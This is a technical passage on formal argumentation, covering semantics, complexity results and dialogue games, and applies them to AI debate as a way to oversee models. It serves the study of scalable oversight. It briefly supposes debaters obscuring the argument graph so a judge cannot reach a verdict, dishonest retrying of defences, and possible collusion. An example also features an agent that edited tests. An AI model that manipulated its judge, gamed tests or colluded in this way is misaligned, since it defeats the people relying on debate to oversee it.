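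In *Collapse in Formal Argumentation Systems*, Caminada had already found this problem in several systems. His later review defines two properties that rule it out. A system has non-interference if merging two bodies of information with no shared vocabulary leaves the conclusions about each unchanged. It has crash resistance if no body of information can make every unrelated body of information irrelevant when the two are merged. Under stable semantics, John and Mary's four statements cause a crash because there is no stable set, whatever other information the system contains.

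One repair, by Yining Wu and Mikołaj Podlaszewski, removes every argument whose steps contradict each other. It achieves both properties and still satisfies the three postulates, but only if the rules have no priorities. Diana Grooters and Prakken instead apply strict rules only to consistent sets of statements and never apply two strict rules in a row. Their system allows priorities and stops contradictions from implying everything, but they proved only weakened versions of closure and indirect consistency.

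Removing all self-attacking arguments can violate closure, the requirement that whatever strictly follows from accepted conclusions is also accepted. Suppose a witness says that he is not credible. If he is not credible, it strictly follows that his word is no reason to believe this. The argument for that second conclusion attacks itself, because it relies on his word. If a judge deletes it, the judge accepts on the witness's word alone that he is not credible, but does not accept what strictly follows. Caminada describes this violation in abstract form. Deleting self-attacking arguments never changes the weakly admissible sets of Baumann and colleagues, so their semantics should violate closure here too, though this is an inference from the two results.

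The usual repairs also assume that someone has time to check every argument. *A dialectical formalisation of preferred subtheories reasoning under resource bounds* (van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil) points out that standard versions of classical argumentation test each argument's premises for consistency and redundancy, and that the redundancy test belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The paper's version drops both tests. It distinguishes the premises a speaker is committed to from those borrowed from an opponent for the sake of argument, so a speaker can borrow an opponent's premises and derive a contradiction from them. This version still satisfies consistency and closure when resources are limited. It also prevents contamination if the proof method excludes irrelevant premises, or if adding unrelated premises never makes an argument stronger. In an AI debate, a rule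 like this would leave the search for contradictions to the debaters instead of the judge.

### Floating conclusions

Sometimes both sides of a dispute lead to the same conclusion, which logicians call a floating conclusion. For example, we can conclude that Nixon was interested in politics whether or not he was a pacifist.

In argumentation frameworks, whether a sceptical reasoner accepts a floating conclusion depends on how sceptical acceptance is defined. One definition requires a single argument for the conclusion that belongs to every preferred set, which rules out floating conclusions. The other requires only that every preferred set contain some argument for the conclusion. Grounded semantics leaves Nixon's interest in politics undecided under either definition, because it gives only one set and that set leaves his pacifism open.

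John Horty argued in 2002 that accepting floating conclusions can be a mistake. He imagined someone who wants to buy a yacht and can pay for it only by inheriting half a million dollars. Both parents are dying, and each has that amount. One reliable sibling says that the father will leave this person the money and the mother will not, and another equally reliable sibling says the reverse. Either report implies an inheritance of half a million, but Horty thought it would be rash to put down a large deposit, because each report is a reason to doubt the other and both could be wrong.

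Prakken replied that the example contains unstated information. When two people contradict each other about the same wills, that is evidence neither knows what the wills contain. Stating this as an undercutter of both reports blocks the conclusion without rejecting the general pattern of reasoning. Nothing similar undercuts the inference about Nixon. Another possible reply is that the buyer may reasonably believe in the inheritance and still refuse to risk a large sum on it.

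A short calculation supports Prakken's diagnosis. Suppose each sibling is right nine times in ten and their errors are independent. They cannot both be right, so either exactly one is right (probability 0.18) or both are wrong (probability 0.01). The chance that one of them is right is therefore 0.18/0.19, or about 95%, compared with 90% for either sibling alone. The conclusion becomes unsafe when the errors have a common cause, for instance if both siblings are guessing. In AI debate, debaters that are copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, so when they reach the same answer by incompatible routes, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

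### Ruling on one claim at a time

Some debate protocols divide a question into smaller claims and have the judge rule on them separately. The rationality postulates concern reasoning systems, so applying them to such a judge is an inference. Suppose Alice defends three claims about the patch in three debates:

- The patch changes the parser, according to the diff.
- Every change to the parser triggers a security scan, according to the project's documentation.
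- No security scan ran, according to the scanner's log.

Each claim has good support, and nothing in its own debate counts against it. The judge rightly accepts all three on the evidence presented. But the first two claims imply that a scan ran. Alice could use them to argue that the patch is safe, and use the third to argue that it did not delay the release.

One remedy is to let Bob use earlier rulings as premises, which has the same effect as adding transposed rules. When the third claim comes up, he can argue from the first two that a scan must have run. But if the earlier rulings are final, whichever claim comes last will lose, even though nothing shows that its evidence is the weakest. A fairer protocol would reopen all three claims and let Bob argue that one of them is false without saying which.

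Bob also has to find the contradiction, which may appear only when many claims are combined. Twenty accepted claims form 190 pairs but more than a million combinations in all.

There is also a case against demanding closure from a judge. In *Rethinking the Rationality Postulates for Argumentation-Based Inference*, Prakken discusses a lottery with a million tickets and one prize. It is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but these beliefs together imply that no ticket will win. Prakken holds that a person can rationally accept each belief and reject their conjunction, because a strict step that combines several uncertain claims also combines their uncertainty. He therefore allows attacks on a conclusion that a strict step draws from at least two uncertain arguments. He still requires direct consistency, but requires closure and indirect consistency only for groups of accepted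 arguments with at most one uncertain member.

The same reasoning applies to a long safety argument whose claims do not contradict each other. If it depends on 100 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%. A judge could be right to accept each claim but wrong to call the patch safe. To avoid this mistake, the judge would have to hear a separate debate about the combined conclusion, in which Bob is allowed to point to the accumulated risk without refuting any single claim.

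## How much computation does it take to decide which arguments stand?

Bob's search through a million combinations of twenty claims is an example of a more general problem. A framework with n arguments has 2ⁿ sets of arguments, or about 10³⁰ when n is 100, and most semantics define acceptance by comparing these sets. A judge can find the grounded set without searching through all these sets. For most other semantics, researchers have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm works in every case, unless complexity classes that most experts believe to be different are equal.

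### The cost of each semantics

Dvořák and Dunne measure a problem's size by the number of arguments in the framework, which the algorithm receives as a full list of arguments and attacks. The table below gives their results, along with those of Dvořák and colleagues for weakly preferred sets. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in the class. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to complete semantics. Σ₂ and Π₂ are the two halves of the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Σ₂ questions begin with "there is", and Π₂ questions begin with "for every".

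| Semantics | Is *a* in at least one set? | Is *a* in every set? | Is S one of the sets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P-complete | P-complete | P-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete | polynomial time |
| CF2 | NP-complete | coNP-complete | polynomial time |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂-complete | coNP-complete |
| Semi-stable | Σ₂-complete | Π₂-complete | coNP-complete |
| Weakly preferred (Baumann and colleagues) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

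Computing the grounded set by applying F repeatedly takes at most n + 1 rounds, because every round except the last adds at least one argument. Each round only requires going through the list of attacks.

Under stable semantics, the hard part is finding a stable set. If Alice names a set S that contains *a*, the judge can quickly check that no member attacks another and that S attacks every argument outside it. Credulous acceptance therefore has the form "there is an S", which puts it in NP. Sceptical acceptance has the form "for every S", so Bob can refute it by naming one stable set that lacks *a*.

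To check that an admissible set is preferred, one has to rule out every larger admissible set that contains it. Credulous acceptance doesn't need this check, because any admissible set that contains *a* can be extended to a preferred set that also contains *a*. Alice therefore only has to name one admissible set containing *a*. Sceptical acceptance needs two quantifiers, because for every admissible set S that lacks *a*, there must be a larger admissible set T that contains S. For example, Alice has two incompatible replies to *b*, the arguments *e* and *f*. The admissible sets without *a* are ∅, {e} and {f}. Each is contained in {a, e} or {a, f}, so none of them is preferred, and *a* is in every preferred set.

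Semi-stable semantics does not allow the same shortcut for credulous acceptance, because the admissible set that Alice names may not be contained in any semi-stable set. In the example with the diff, the log and the three monitors, {c} was admissible, but the only semi-stable set was {d, q}.

### Turning a formula into arguments

The standard way to prove that credulous acceptance is NP-hard is to show that a fast algorithm for it would also solve the satisfiability problem. This problem asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a propositional formula true. Dvořák and Dunne describe a translation from formulas to frameworks that almost all hardness proofs in the field reuse. Take the formula

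(v ∨ w) ∧ (¬v ∨ ¬w)

which is true when exactly one of v and w is true. Its two bracketed parts are called clauses. The translation has seven arguments:

- *v*, *¬v*, *w* and *¬w* each claim that a variable is true or that it is false. *v* and *¬v* attack each other, and so do *w* and *¬w*.
- *k₁* claims that the first clause is false. *v* and *w* attack it, because either would make the clause true.
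- *k₂* claims that the second clause is false. *¬v* and *¬w* attack it.
- *t* claims that the whole formula is true. *k₁* and *k₂* attack it.

A stable set has to take a side on each variable, so there is one stable set for each way of choosing.

| Choice | Stable set |
|---|---|
| v true, w false | {v, ¬w, t} |
| v false, w true | {¬v, w, t} |
| both true | {v, w, k₂} |
| both false | {¬v, ¬w, k₁} |

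In general, *t* belongs to some stable set exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and the same holds for preferred sets. For sceptical acceptance, we add an argument that only *t* attacks. This argument is in every stable set exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

Practical disputes can have this form too. Suppose that 50 events in an agent's history each have two records that contradict each other. Bob has raised 200 objections to the patch, and Alice can answer each one by citing any of certain records. To find out whether she can answer every objection without contradicting herself, a judge has to solve a satisfiability problem with 50 variables. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose one record for each event.

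For sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics, a proof that goes back to Paul Dunne and Trevor Bench-Capon adds one more argument, *u*. The argument *u* attacks itself, *w* and *¬w*, and its only other attacker is *t*. An admissible set can therefore contain *w* or *¬w* only if it also contains *t*. The sets {v} and {¬v} are admissible. The first can be extended to {v, ¬w, t} and the second to {¬v, w, t}, so *t* is in every preferred set. Correspondingly, for every value of v, some value of w makes the formula true. If some value of v had no such value of w, the set containing only the argument for that value of v would be a preferred set without *t*.

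### What the logics cost

The main decision problems in default logic are also at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even when its sentences are propositional. Deciding whether a default theory has an extension, or whether a sentence is in at least one extension, is Σ₂-complete. Deciding whether a sentence is in every extension is Π₂-complete. Gottlob and Stillman proved these results independently in 1992, according to Thomas and Vollmer's *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010).

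One of the two quantifiers ranges over extensions, of which a theory with n defaults can have up to 2ⁿ. The other comes from classical logic, since testing whether a justification is consistent with a guessed extension may require going through every way of making the sentences true or false. Dung's frameworks avoid this step because the attacks between arguments are given in advance. When Dvořák and Dunne include building the arguments from a default theory, sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics rises to the third level of the hierarchy.

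Circumscription is also at the second level. Eiter and Gottlob (1993) proved this in *Propositional Circumscription and Extended Closed-World Reasoning are Pi-P2-Complete*, settling an open question. A conclusion follows by circumscription if, for every model in which it is false, there is another model with fewer exceptions, so "for every" is again followed by "there is". More expressive languages require more computation. Bonatti, Lutz and Wolter (2014), in *The Complexity of Circumscription in Description Logic*, studied languages for describing categories and the relations between them. If the user may minimise relations or hold them fixed, some versions require exponential time even for an algorithm that can guess and consult an NP solver. Others are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

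Defeasible logic takes much less computation. Maher's 2001 paper *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* gives an algorithm that finds every conclusion of a propositional theory in time proportional to the theory's size. The algorithm simplifies the theory step by step and never has to go back and try a different guess. It removes each condition it proves from every rule, and it deletes every rule that depends on a condition it has shown can't be proved.

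Some of this speed comes from a restricted language. Rules can mention only single statements and their negations, so no rule can conclude "the diff or the log is wrong". But Maher points out that sceptical default reasoning is coNP-hard even in a simpler language. More of the speed comes from having no alternative extensions to search. Without that search, the reasoner misses conclusions that hold in every extension, such as Nixon's interest in politics.

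Defeasible logic also fails to detect loops. If the only rule is p → p, there is no proof of p, but the logic cannot prove that there is none. It follows from Maher's definitions that empty accusations can block a good conclusion. Suppose two rumours about the patch have only each other as evidence:

- rumour 1 ⇒ rumour 2
- rumour 2 ⇒ rumour 1
- rumour 1 ⇒ ¬safe
- tests pass ⇒ safe

To prove "safe", the reasoner must show that rumour 1 has no proof. That requires showing that rumour 2 has none, which in turn requires showing that rumour 1 has none, so "safe" is never proved. Default logic would accept "safe", because neither rumour can be derived from the facts.

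### Why weak admissibility costs more

The definition of weak admissibility refers to itself, so testing one set may require testing many others. Dvořák and colleagues show that an algorithm can do this with modest memory. To test a set E, it goes through the sets in the reduct by E that contain an attacker of E, one at a time, and tests each in the same way. This can take exponential time, but each level of the recursion works on a smaller graph, so there are at most about n levels, and the algorithm stores only one set and one graph per level.

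To show that the problem is also as hard as anything in PSPACE, they translate formulas with alternating quantifiers into frameworks. For "for every v there is a w such that (v ∨ w) ∧ (¬v ∨ ¬w)", the translation starts with the arguments for the variables and clauses, then adds attacks from *w* and *¬w* on both *v* and *¬v*. It also adds helper arguments, whose odd loops rule out every non-empty set except {v} and {¬v}. The test of {v} goes as follows.

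1. The reduct by {v} no longer contains *¬v* or *k₁*. What remains is the graph for the formula with v set to true, where only the second clause still matters.
2. In that graph, *¬w* attacks every other argument, so {¬w} is weakly admissible.
3. Since *¬w* attacks *v*, the set {v} is not weakly admissible.

The set {*¬v*} fails in the same way because of *w*. Both sets fail because, for each value of *v*, some value of *w* makes the formula true. The last step of the translation adds an argument that only *v* and *¬v* attack. Neither attacker is serious, so this argument is weakly admissible, which shows that the quantified formula is true.

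The pattern repeats with more variables. A value for one variable passes the test exactly when neither value for the next variable passes it, which reproduces the alternation between "for every" and "there is".

### Graphs that are easier to judge

All these results concern the worst case over all graphs. Some kinds of graph are much easier.

| Graph | Preferred, at least one set | Preferred, every set | Weakly preferred |
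|---|---|---|---|
| Any | NP-complete | Π₂-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No odd loops | NP-complete | coNP-complete | NP-complete and coNP-complete |
| No even loops | polynomial | polynomial | at least NP-hard and coNP-hard |
| Two sides, with no attacks within a side | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| All attacks mutual, no self-attacks | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| No loops | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

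Where the last column lists two classes, the first is for deciding whether an argument is in at least one set, and the second is for deciding whether it is in every set. Without odd loops, the preferred sets are exactly the stable sets, so there is no need to check separately that a set is as large as possible. Without even loops, there is only one preferred set. Removing even loops helps less under weakly preferred semantics, because two odd loops that share an argument can still leave a choice between two sets.

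The fourth row applies to debate if debaters may not attack their own arguments, as suggested in the section on self-defeating arguments, because every attack then goes from one side to the other. Dvořák and Dunne describe a simple procedure for such graphs. It starts with the set of all Alice's arguments, deletes any that the set does not defend, and repeats until nothing changes. The arguments that remain are the ones she can defend. The procedure then does the same for Bob. An argument is in every preferred set exactly when none of its attackers remains. In the dispute between the diff and the log, *a* and *c* remain for Alice and *b* and *d* for Bob, so no argument is in every preferred set.

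So the ban on attacking one's own arguments would make acceptance easy to compute, as well as preventing the stalling tactics it was meant to stop. But if the graph also contains even one argument that belongs to neither side, such as a witness statement attacked by both debaters, credulous acceptance can be NP-hard again. Even with only two sides, it is NP-hard to decide whether one of Alice's arguments and one of Bob's can stand together.

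A graph can also be easy if removing a few arguments would break every loop. In the dispute between the diff and the log, removing *c* is enough. An algorithm can try each of the three labels for *c* and work out the rest, which gives the three positions of trusting the diff, trusting the log and trusting neither. If k arguments must be removed to break every loop, there are 3ᵏ combinations of labels to try, which is 243 for k = 5 but about 3.5 billion for k = 20. The work for each combination grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the graph. Similarly, Dvořák and colleagues show that under weakly preferred semantics, the time to check a given set grows exponentially only with the size of the largest strongly connected component.

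### When the arguments never run out

Default reasoning is undecidable in first-order logic, which can make statements about everything in an unlimited domain. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether a first-order sentence is provable, although a program can list the provable ones. Default logic is harder still because it relies on what is *not* provable. Suppose there are no facts and the only default is "if β is consistent, conclude β". Then β is in the extension exactly when ¬β is not provable, and no program can list the sentences that are not provable. First-order defeasible logic is also undecidable, but Maher notes that a program can list its conclusions. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) presents a later variant for large collections of rules. It keeps the linear running time for propositional theories but takes exponential time for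 arbitrary ones.

A finite set of rules can also generate infinitely many arguments, as can a subject such as science, in which new studies keep appearing. Andrews and San Mauro (2024), in *On Computational Problems for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks*, considered infinite frameworks in which a program can tell whether one argument attacks another. Whether an argument belongs to some admissible set is undecidable, even within certain fixed frameworks. The problem is much harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop. Running a computation for any finite time gives no useful evidence about whether the argument belongs to such a set.

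The problem is easier if every argument has finitely many attackers and a program can list them. *Complexity in Finitary Argumentation* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) shows that if an argument in such a framework belongs to no admissible set, a search will establish this in finite time. To defend *a*, one has to pick a counterattack for each attacker, then defend those counterattacks, and so on. Each step has finitely many options, so the attempts form a tree with finitely many branches at each point. By König's lemma, such a tree either has an endless branch, which describes a complete defence, or stops growing at some finite depth, which a search can detect. A judge could therefore accept *a* provisionally and withdraw that acceptance if the search ends. Some questions remain as hard as before, such as whether an argument belongs to an infinite conflict-free set.

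### Is this the same problem as debate?

Irving and colleagues' theorem, that optimal debate can answer any question in PSPACE, also relies on formulas with alternating quantifiers. One can play the test for weak admissibility as a debate too, although it was not presented as one. Alice names a conflict-free set. The judge deletes it and everything it attacks, and Bob has to name a conflict-free set among the remaining arguments that attacks hers. They continue this way, taking turns, until one of them has no reply and loses. Each move removes at least one argument, so there are at most n moves, and the judge only has to check that each move is legal. Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics takes two moves, in which Bob names an admissible set without *a* and Alice extends it to a larger one.

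But the two results measure size differently. Dvořák and Dunne count the arguments on a written list. Irving and colleagues measure the length of the question, and the debaters may use any statement short enough for the judge to read. A debate of ten 100-bit statements has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) possible transcripts, so nobody could write out the whole graph.

We can still describe that graph. Each partial transcript stands for the claim that whoever spoke last will win if both sides play perfectly from there. Each transcript that adds one more statement attacks the one it extends, and a verdict against the last speaker attacks the full transcript. This graph has no loops, so Dung's semantics all agree on it. The claim for an opening statement is in the grounded set exactly when the debater who made it can force a win.

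On this reading, which is an inference and not part of the published theorem, optimal debate uses the semantics in the table that is easiest to compute, but on an exponentially large graph. Weak admissibility is harder to compute and reaches PSPACE even on a small graph.

A result about one problem therefore does not automatically apply to the other. The polynomial-time algorithm for grounded acceptance would never finish on the tree of all possible debates. But a finished transcript with 20 arguments has only about a million sets of arguments, so a computer could apply most of the semantics above by checking every set. For a transcript of that size, choosing good statements is likely to take far more computation than deciding which of them stand.

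Worst-case results also provide little information about typical graphs. The hard examples above have many unresolved conflicts that bear on the same objections, while ordinary disputes may have only a few. Evidence from practice is limited. Dvořák and Dunne cite the first international competition for argumentation software, where tasks for preferred semantics appeared significantly harder than those for stable or complete semantics. This matches the order in the table but doesn't show how hard a real debate would be.

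A debater who would lose under a correct verdict, however, may try to make the graph hard to evaluate by introducing records that contradict the opponent's until the judge can no longer work out what follows from them. Two of the results above suggest remedies. The judge could enforce the ban on attacking one's own arguments, so that acceptance can be decided in polynomial time however many conflicts there are. Or the protocol could limit how many conflicts may remain unresolved at once, since the running time depends mainly on k and much less on the length of the transcript.

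## Can a dialogue between two players decide whether an argument stands?

A judge who has the whole graph can run an algorithm on it to decide whether an argument stands. Logicians have also turned this calculation into games in which a proponent defends an argument and an opponent attacks it, and have proved which of Dung's semantics each game's result matches. AI debate has a similar form, so these theorems help show what a given set of debating rules would decide.

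### The grounded game

The proponent begins with the argument in question. The players then take turns, and each must attack the other's last argument. The opponent may repeat arguments, but the proponent may not. A player with no legal move loses.

One win proves little, because the opponent may have chosen a poor attack. Suppose Bob knows an objection to *a* that Alice cannot answer, but he raises the edited tests instead. Alice replies that the edit only corrected a typo, and she wins even though no admissible set contains *a*. The theorem is therefore about winning strategies. Modgil and Caminada's *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* describes a winning strategy as a tree that contains every legal reply by the opponent and one answer to each, with the proponent winning every branch. The proponent has one exactly when the argument is in the grounded set.

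To prove this for finite frameworks, suppose the argument is in the grounded set. Applying F repeatedly builds that set in rounds. If an argument added in one round has an attacker, some argument from an earlier round attacks that attacker. The proponent can therefore always answer with an argument from an earlier round than her last one, so she never repeats herself and eventually reaches an argument that nothing attacks.

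If the argument is outside the grounded set, it must have an attacker that no member of the grounded set attacks, since otherwise the grounded set would defend the argument and contain it. The opponent plays that attacker. Any argument the proponent answers with is also outside the grounded set, so the opponent can do the same next turn. He therefore always has a move, while the proponent eventually runs out because she cannot repeat an argument.

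### Who may repeat

In 2000, Gerard Vreeswijk and Henry Prakken devised a game for credulous acceptance under preferred semantics. In Modgil and Caminada's version, the proponent may repeat arguments but may not use arguments that attack each other. The opponent may not repeat arguments.

In the patch example, the edited tests (*b*) count against the patch's safety (*a*), the diff (*c*) counts against *b*, and the diff and the log (*d*) contradict each other.

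| Move | Proponent may not repeat | Opponent may not repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Alice) | *a* | *a* |
| 2 (Bob) | *b* | *b* |
| 3 (Alice) | *c* | *c* |
| 4 (Bob) | *d* | *d* |
| 5 (Alice) | no legal move | *c* |
| 6 (Bob) | | no legal move |
| Winner | Bob | Alice |

Both columns use the same graph, and neither player could have done better. Bob wins the first game because the grounded set is empty. Alice wins the second because {a, c} is a preferred set.

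In general, a proponent whose argument belongs to an admissible set can answer every attack with an argument from that set, until the opponent runs out of new attacks. Conversely, if the proponent has a winning strategy, her arguments answer every attack on them, and they form an admissible set if they are also conflict-free.

Modgil and Caminada also describe a shorter version, in which the opponent may not use any argument that the proponent's arguments already attack. Since *c* attacks *d*, Bob cannot mention the log, and Alice wins after three moves. The verdict is still correct for credulous acceptance, but a judge reading the transcript would not learn that any record contradicts the diff. Modgil and Caminada warn that such gains in efficiency often make the result harder to explain.

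### Contradictions between branches

The proponent's arguments must not attack each other anywhere in the strategy, even across branches. Suppose Bob has two objections to *a*, and Alice can answer one only with the diff and the other only with the log, which contradicts the diff. She wins each branch, because when Bob uses the other record to attack hers, she can repeat hers in reply. But defending *a* against both objections requires both records, so *a* belongs to no admissible set.

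The grounded game needs no separate check for this, because a winning strategy against an unrestricted opponent is always conflict-free. An AI debate that follows a single branch does need a check, because the judge would hear Alice rely on either the diff or the log, depending on which objection Bob raised, and would never see that the two answers contradict each other. This is an inference from the games, but it suggests letting Bob ask how Alice would have answered his other objection.

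Caminada bases the version in *Preferred Semantics as Socratic Discussion* on such questions. Its players, M and S, are named after Menexenus and Socrates, two speakers in one of Plato's dialogues. The rules are as follows.

- M claims to have a reasonable position in which a certain argument is in.
- S chooses any attacker of any argument that M has claimed, and asks why it is out. S may not ask about the same attacker twice.
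- M answers with an argument that attacks the one S has just asked about. M may give the same answer more than once.
- S wins if both players have used the same argument, or if M has no answer. M wins when S has no questions left.

Suppose M defends *a* against Bob's two objections. S asks about the first, and M answers with the diff. S then returns to *a* and asks about the second, and M answers with the log. S points out that the diff attacks the log, so M has to reject the diff after relying on it, and loses.

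S does not have to believe the consequences he draws from M's claims. In one of Caminada's examples, the proponent predicts a tax cut because politicians promised one. The opponent replies that a tax cut would cause a budget deficit, that the deficit would lead to a fine from the EU, and that the fine would rule out a tax cut. The opponent is not himself predicting a fine. The proponent can defend his prediction by attacking one of these steps, such as by showing that the EU has stopped issuing fines during a financial crisis. An AI debate that treated everything Bob said as his own claim would discourage this kind of objection.

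### Proof from a single game

A single win for M proves that an admissible set contains the argument. The game continues until S has asked about every attacker, so M's claims defend each other even if S chose his questions badly. In *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, Caminada reports that M can win in 2k + 1 moves, where k is the number of arguments that M's position must reject. In the example of the diff and the log, M rejects *b* and *d*, so the game takes five moves.

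Grounded semantics has a similar game, in which the proponent tries to convince the opponent that he has to accept the argument. The opponent concedes an argument once none of his attacks on it remain, and retracts an attack once he has conceded an argument that defeats it. In the original patch example, Alice claims *a*, Bob raises *b*, and Alice claims *c*. Bob has no attack on *c*, so he concedes *c*, retracts *b* and concedes *a*. If the players put forward any argument twice, the proponent loses, because she has to keep the discussion from going in circles.

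A winning strategy in the older grounded game is a tree, which can be much longer because the same objections may appear in several branches and the answers are repeated in each. *Strong admissibility revisited* describes a family of graphs where this repetition grows exponentially. By the paper's formulas, a graph of 80 arguments needs a tree with over a million branches, while the newer game takes 160 moves.

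### A debate tree as an attack graph

In the attack graph of a whole debate, described earlier, each position is the claim that the last player to speak will win with perfect play. Replies and verdicts against that player attack the claim. A small example shows how to evaluate such a graph.

Suppose Alice says the patch is safe. Bob has two possible objections, Alice has two possible replies to each, and then the judge rules.

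| Bob's objection | Alice's reply | The judge rules for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited the tests. | The edit corrected a typo. | Alice |
| The agent edited the tests. | Agents often edit tests. | Bob |
| The patch writes passwords to a log file. | It only records that a login failed. | Alice |
| The patch writes passwords to a log file. | Nobody reads that file. | Bob |

There are seven positions, one after Alice's opening statement, two after Bob's objections and four after her replies. The grounded set can be computed from the end:

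1. Nothing attacks the two verdicts for Bob, so they are in, and the two positions they attack are out.
2. Nothing attacks the two positions where the judge rules for Alice, so they are in.
3. Each of Bob's objections has one of these winning replies, so both of his positions are out.
4. Both attackers of Alice's opening position are out, so it is in.

Alice can therefore force a win. Game theorists call this method backward induction. A move wins exactly when every possible reply loses, and by the same rule an argument is labelled "in" exactly when all its attackers are labelled "out". The two calculations therefore agree on every finite debate tree.

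The example also shows which of the judge's errors affect the result. If the judge wrongly rules for Bob after the reply about failed logins, Alice has no winning answer to the objection about passwords, and her opening position is out. If the judge wrongly accepts "nobody reads that file", the result does not change, because Alice already had a winning reply.

A debate tree has no loops even if the arguments do, because repeating an argument creates a new position. In the dispute between the diff and the log, the players could play *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *c*, *d* and so on forever. The rule against repetition ends this sequence after the first *d* if it applies to the proponent, and after the second *c* if it applies to the opponent. Dung's semantics all agree on a tree without loops, so the choice between grounded and preferred semantics depends on this rule.

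A limit on the number of statements can have the same effect. After four statements, nobody has answered the log, and after five, nobody has answered the diff. If the judge accepts whatever is unanswered, the verdict on the patch depends on whether the limit is even or odd. The prime-counting debate avoids this problem because the judge can test the final claim directly.

### How long a dispute can take

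Dunne and Bench-Capon (2001), in *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes*, studied how long disputes can be in another version of the preferred game. A Defender tries to build an admissible set around an argument, and a Challenger tries to stop her. Each normally has to answer the other's latest argument. If the Challenger has no further attack there, he may go back to the most recent point where he has a new one. If the Defender has no answer, she may retract everything except the original argument and start again, but she may not reuse a combination of arguments that has already failed.

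For any given argument, the same player wins every completed dispute, though mistakes can make the dispute longer. Suppose an argument faces two objections, and the Defender can answer the first with either of two records, one of which conflicts with the only record that answers the second objection. If she chooses the conflicting record first, she has to retract it, and the dispute can take eight moves instead of the four it takes with the other record.

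Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that the shortest successful defence always takes two moves for each argument the Defender needs to add. In the example she needs two records, so it takes four moves. Finding those arguments may still be hard, because deciding credulous acceptance is NP-complete.

Showing that no defence exists can take far longer. Consider the formula

(v ∨ w) ∧ (v ∨ ¬w) ∧ (¬v ∨ w) ∧ (¬v ∨ ¬w)

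No choice of true and false for v and w makes all four clauses true. In the graph for this formula, the argument *t* claims that it is true, and the Challenger attacks *t* by claiming that a particular clause is false. Dunne and Bench-Capon work through a rebuttal that takes 15 moves:

1. The Defender answers the first two attacks with *v* and then *w*, but has no answer to the attack from the clause ¬v ∨ ¬w. She retracts, and may not combine *v* and *w* again.
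2. She tries *w*. The Challenger uses the clause v ∨ ¬w, which she could answer only with *v* or *¬w*. The first combination has already failed and the second is contradictory, so she retracts *w*.
3. She tries *v*. The Challenger uses the clause ¬v ∨ w, and she has to retract *v* for the same reason.
4. The Challenger uses the clause v ∨ w again. Both possible answers have now failed.

Each retraction records a small result, such as "v and w cannot both be true". Dunne and Bench-Capon showed how to turn these results into lines of a formal proof that the formula is false. The proof uses a system invented by the logician Gerhard Gentzen, but without its cut rule, which lets a proof establish a general lemma once and then use it elsewhere. Let L be the number of lines in the shortest such proof and δ the number of moves in the shortest rebuttal. For a formula with n variables and m clauses,

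L ≤ δ + 2n + m

Gentzen proved that the cut rule is never necessary, but leaving it out can make proofs much longer. Alasdair Urquhart found families of formulas whose shortest proofs have polynomial length with the rule and exponential length without it. By the inequality, the shortest rebuttals for those formulas must also be exponentially long, even if the Challenger plays perfectly.

Letting the Defender go back only part of the way would help little, since it shortens disputes by at most a polynomial factor. Letting the players prove and reuse lemmas might help more, but Dunne and Bench-Capon left open which changes would make a protocol more powerful. They also think it unlikely that any reasonable protocol could settle every dispute in a polynomial number of moves, because NP would equal coNP if every rebuttal were that short and easy to check.

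Irving and colleagues' theorem that short debates can settle every coNP question does not contradict this, because the judge of a short debate has to trust that Alice played well. A completed rebuttal shows that no defence exists even if the Defender played badly, so it has to deal with every defence she could try. In a short debate, Alice presents one combination of records and Bob shows what is wrong with it. Her loss is evidence that no better combination exists only if she would have found and presented one.

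### What the rules of an AI debate decide

The games above assume that both players know every argument, so their theorems do not apply when a debater hides an argument or cannot find a refutation in time. Even with perfect players, the designers of a protocol have to settle several questions that they may not have thought of as choices about logic.

Dialogue rules differ on whether a debater may withdraw a bad answer. In the 2018 holiday example, Alice loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii, whereas Dunne and Bench-Capon's Defender can start again without a penalty. Perfect players never need to retract, so the rule matters only when players make mistakes. Forbidding retraction keeps debates short and gives debaters a reason to begin with their best argument, but a true claim can lose because of one poor reply. Allowing retraction protects the claim, but a dishonest debater could keep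 trying new defences until the opponent fails to refute one.

The burden of proof can matter even more. When the diff and the log contradict each other, Alice loses the grounded game as the proponent of *a*. Bob also loses it as the proponent of *b*, because Alice can repeat *c* against *d* and he cannot repeat *d*. Under the preferred rules, both would win as proponents. The same evidence can therefore lead to different verdicts, depending on who has to defend a claim and under which rules.

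A protocol could hold two debates under the grounded rules, with Alice defending *a* in one and Bob defending *b* in the other. If both proponents lost, the judge would know that the dispute was unresolved and could have someone inspect the records. This would take twice as much work and would not remove the incentive to stall.

Caminada describes a related procedure for ideal semantics. After Alice has successfully defended a position, the players play new games to see whether anyone can defend one of the arguments she rejected. In the patch example, Bob can defend the log, so Alice's position fails the test. But if Bob had lost, that would not have proved the log indefensible, because he might have chosen the wrong replies.

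The burden of proof need not be the same for every claim in a debate. Prakken's *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning* defines a game that applies grounded rules to beliefs and preferred rules to choices about what to do. Under such rules, Alice would have to answer every unresolved doubt about her claim that a patch is safe. If two safe patches were equally good and the developer could install only one, Alice could recommend either without showing that the other was worse.

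## Do debaters gain by withholding arguments or by colluding?

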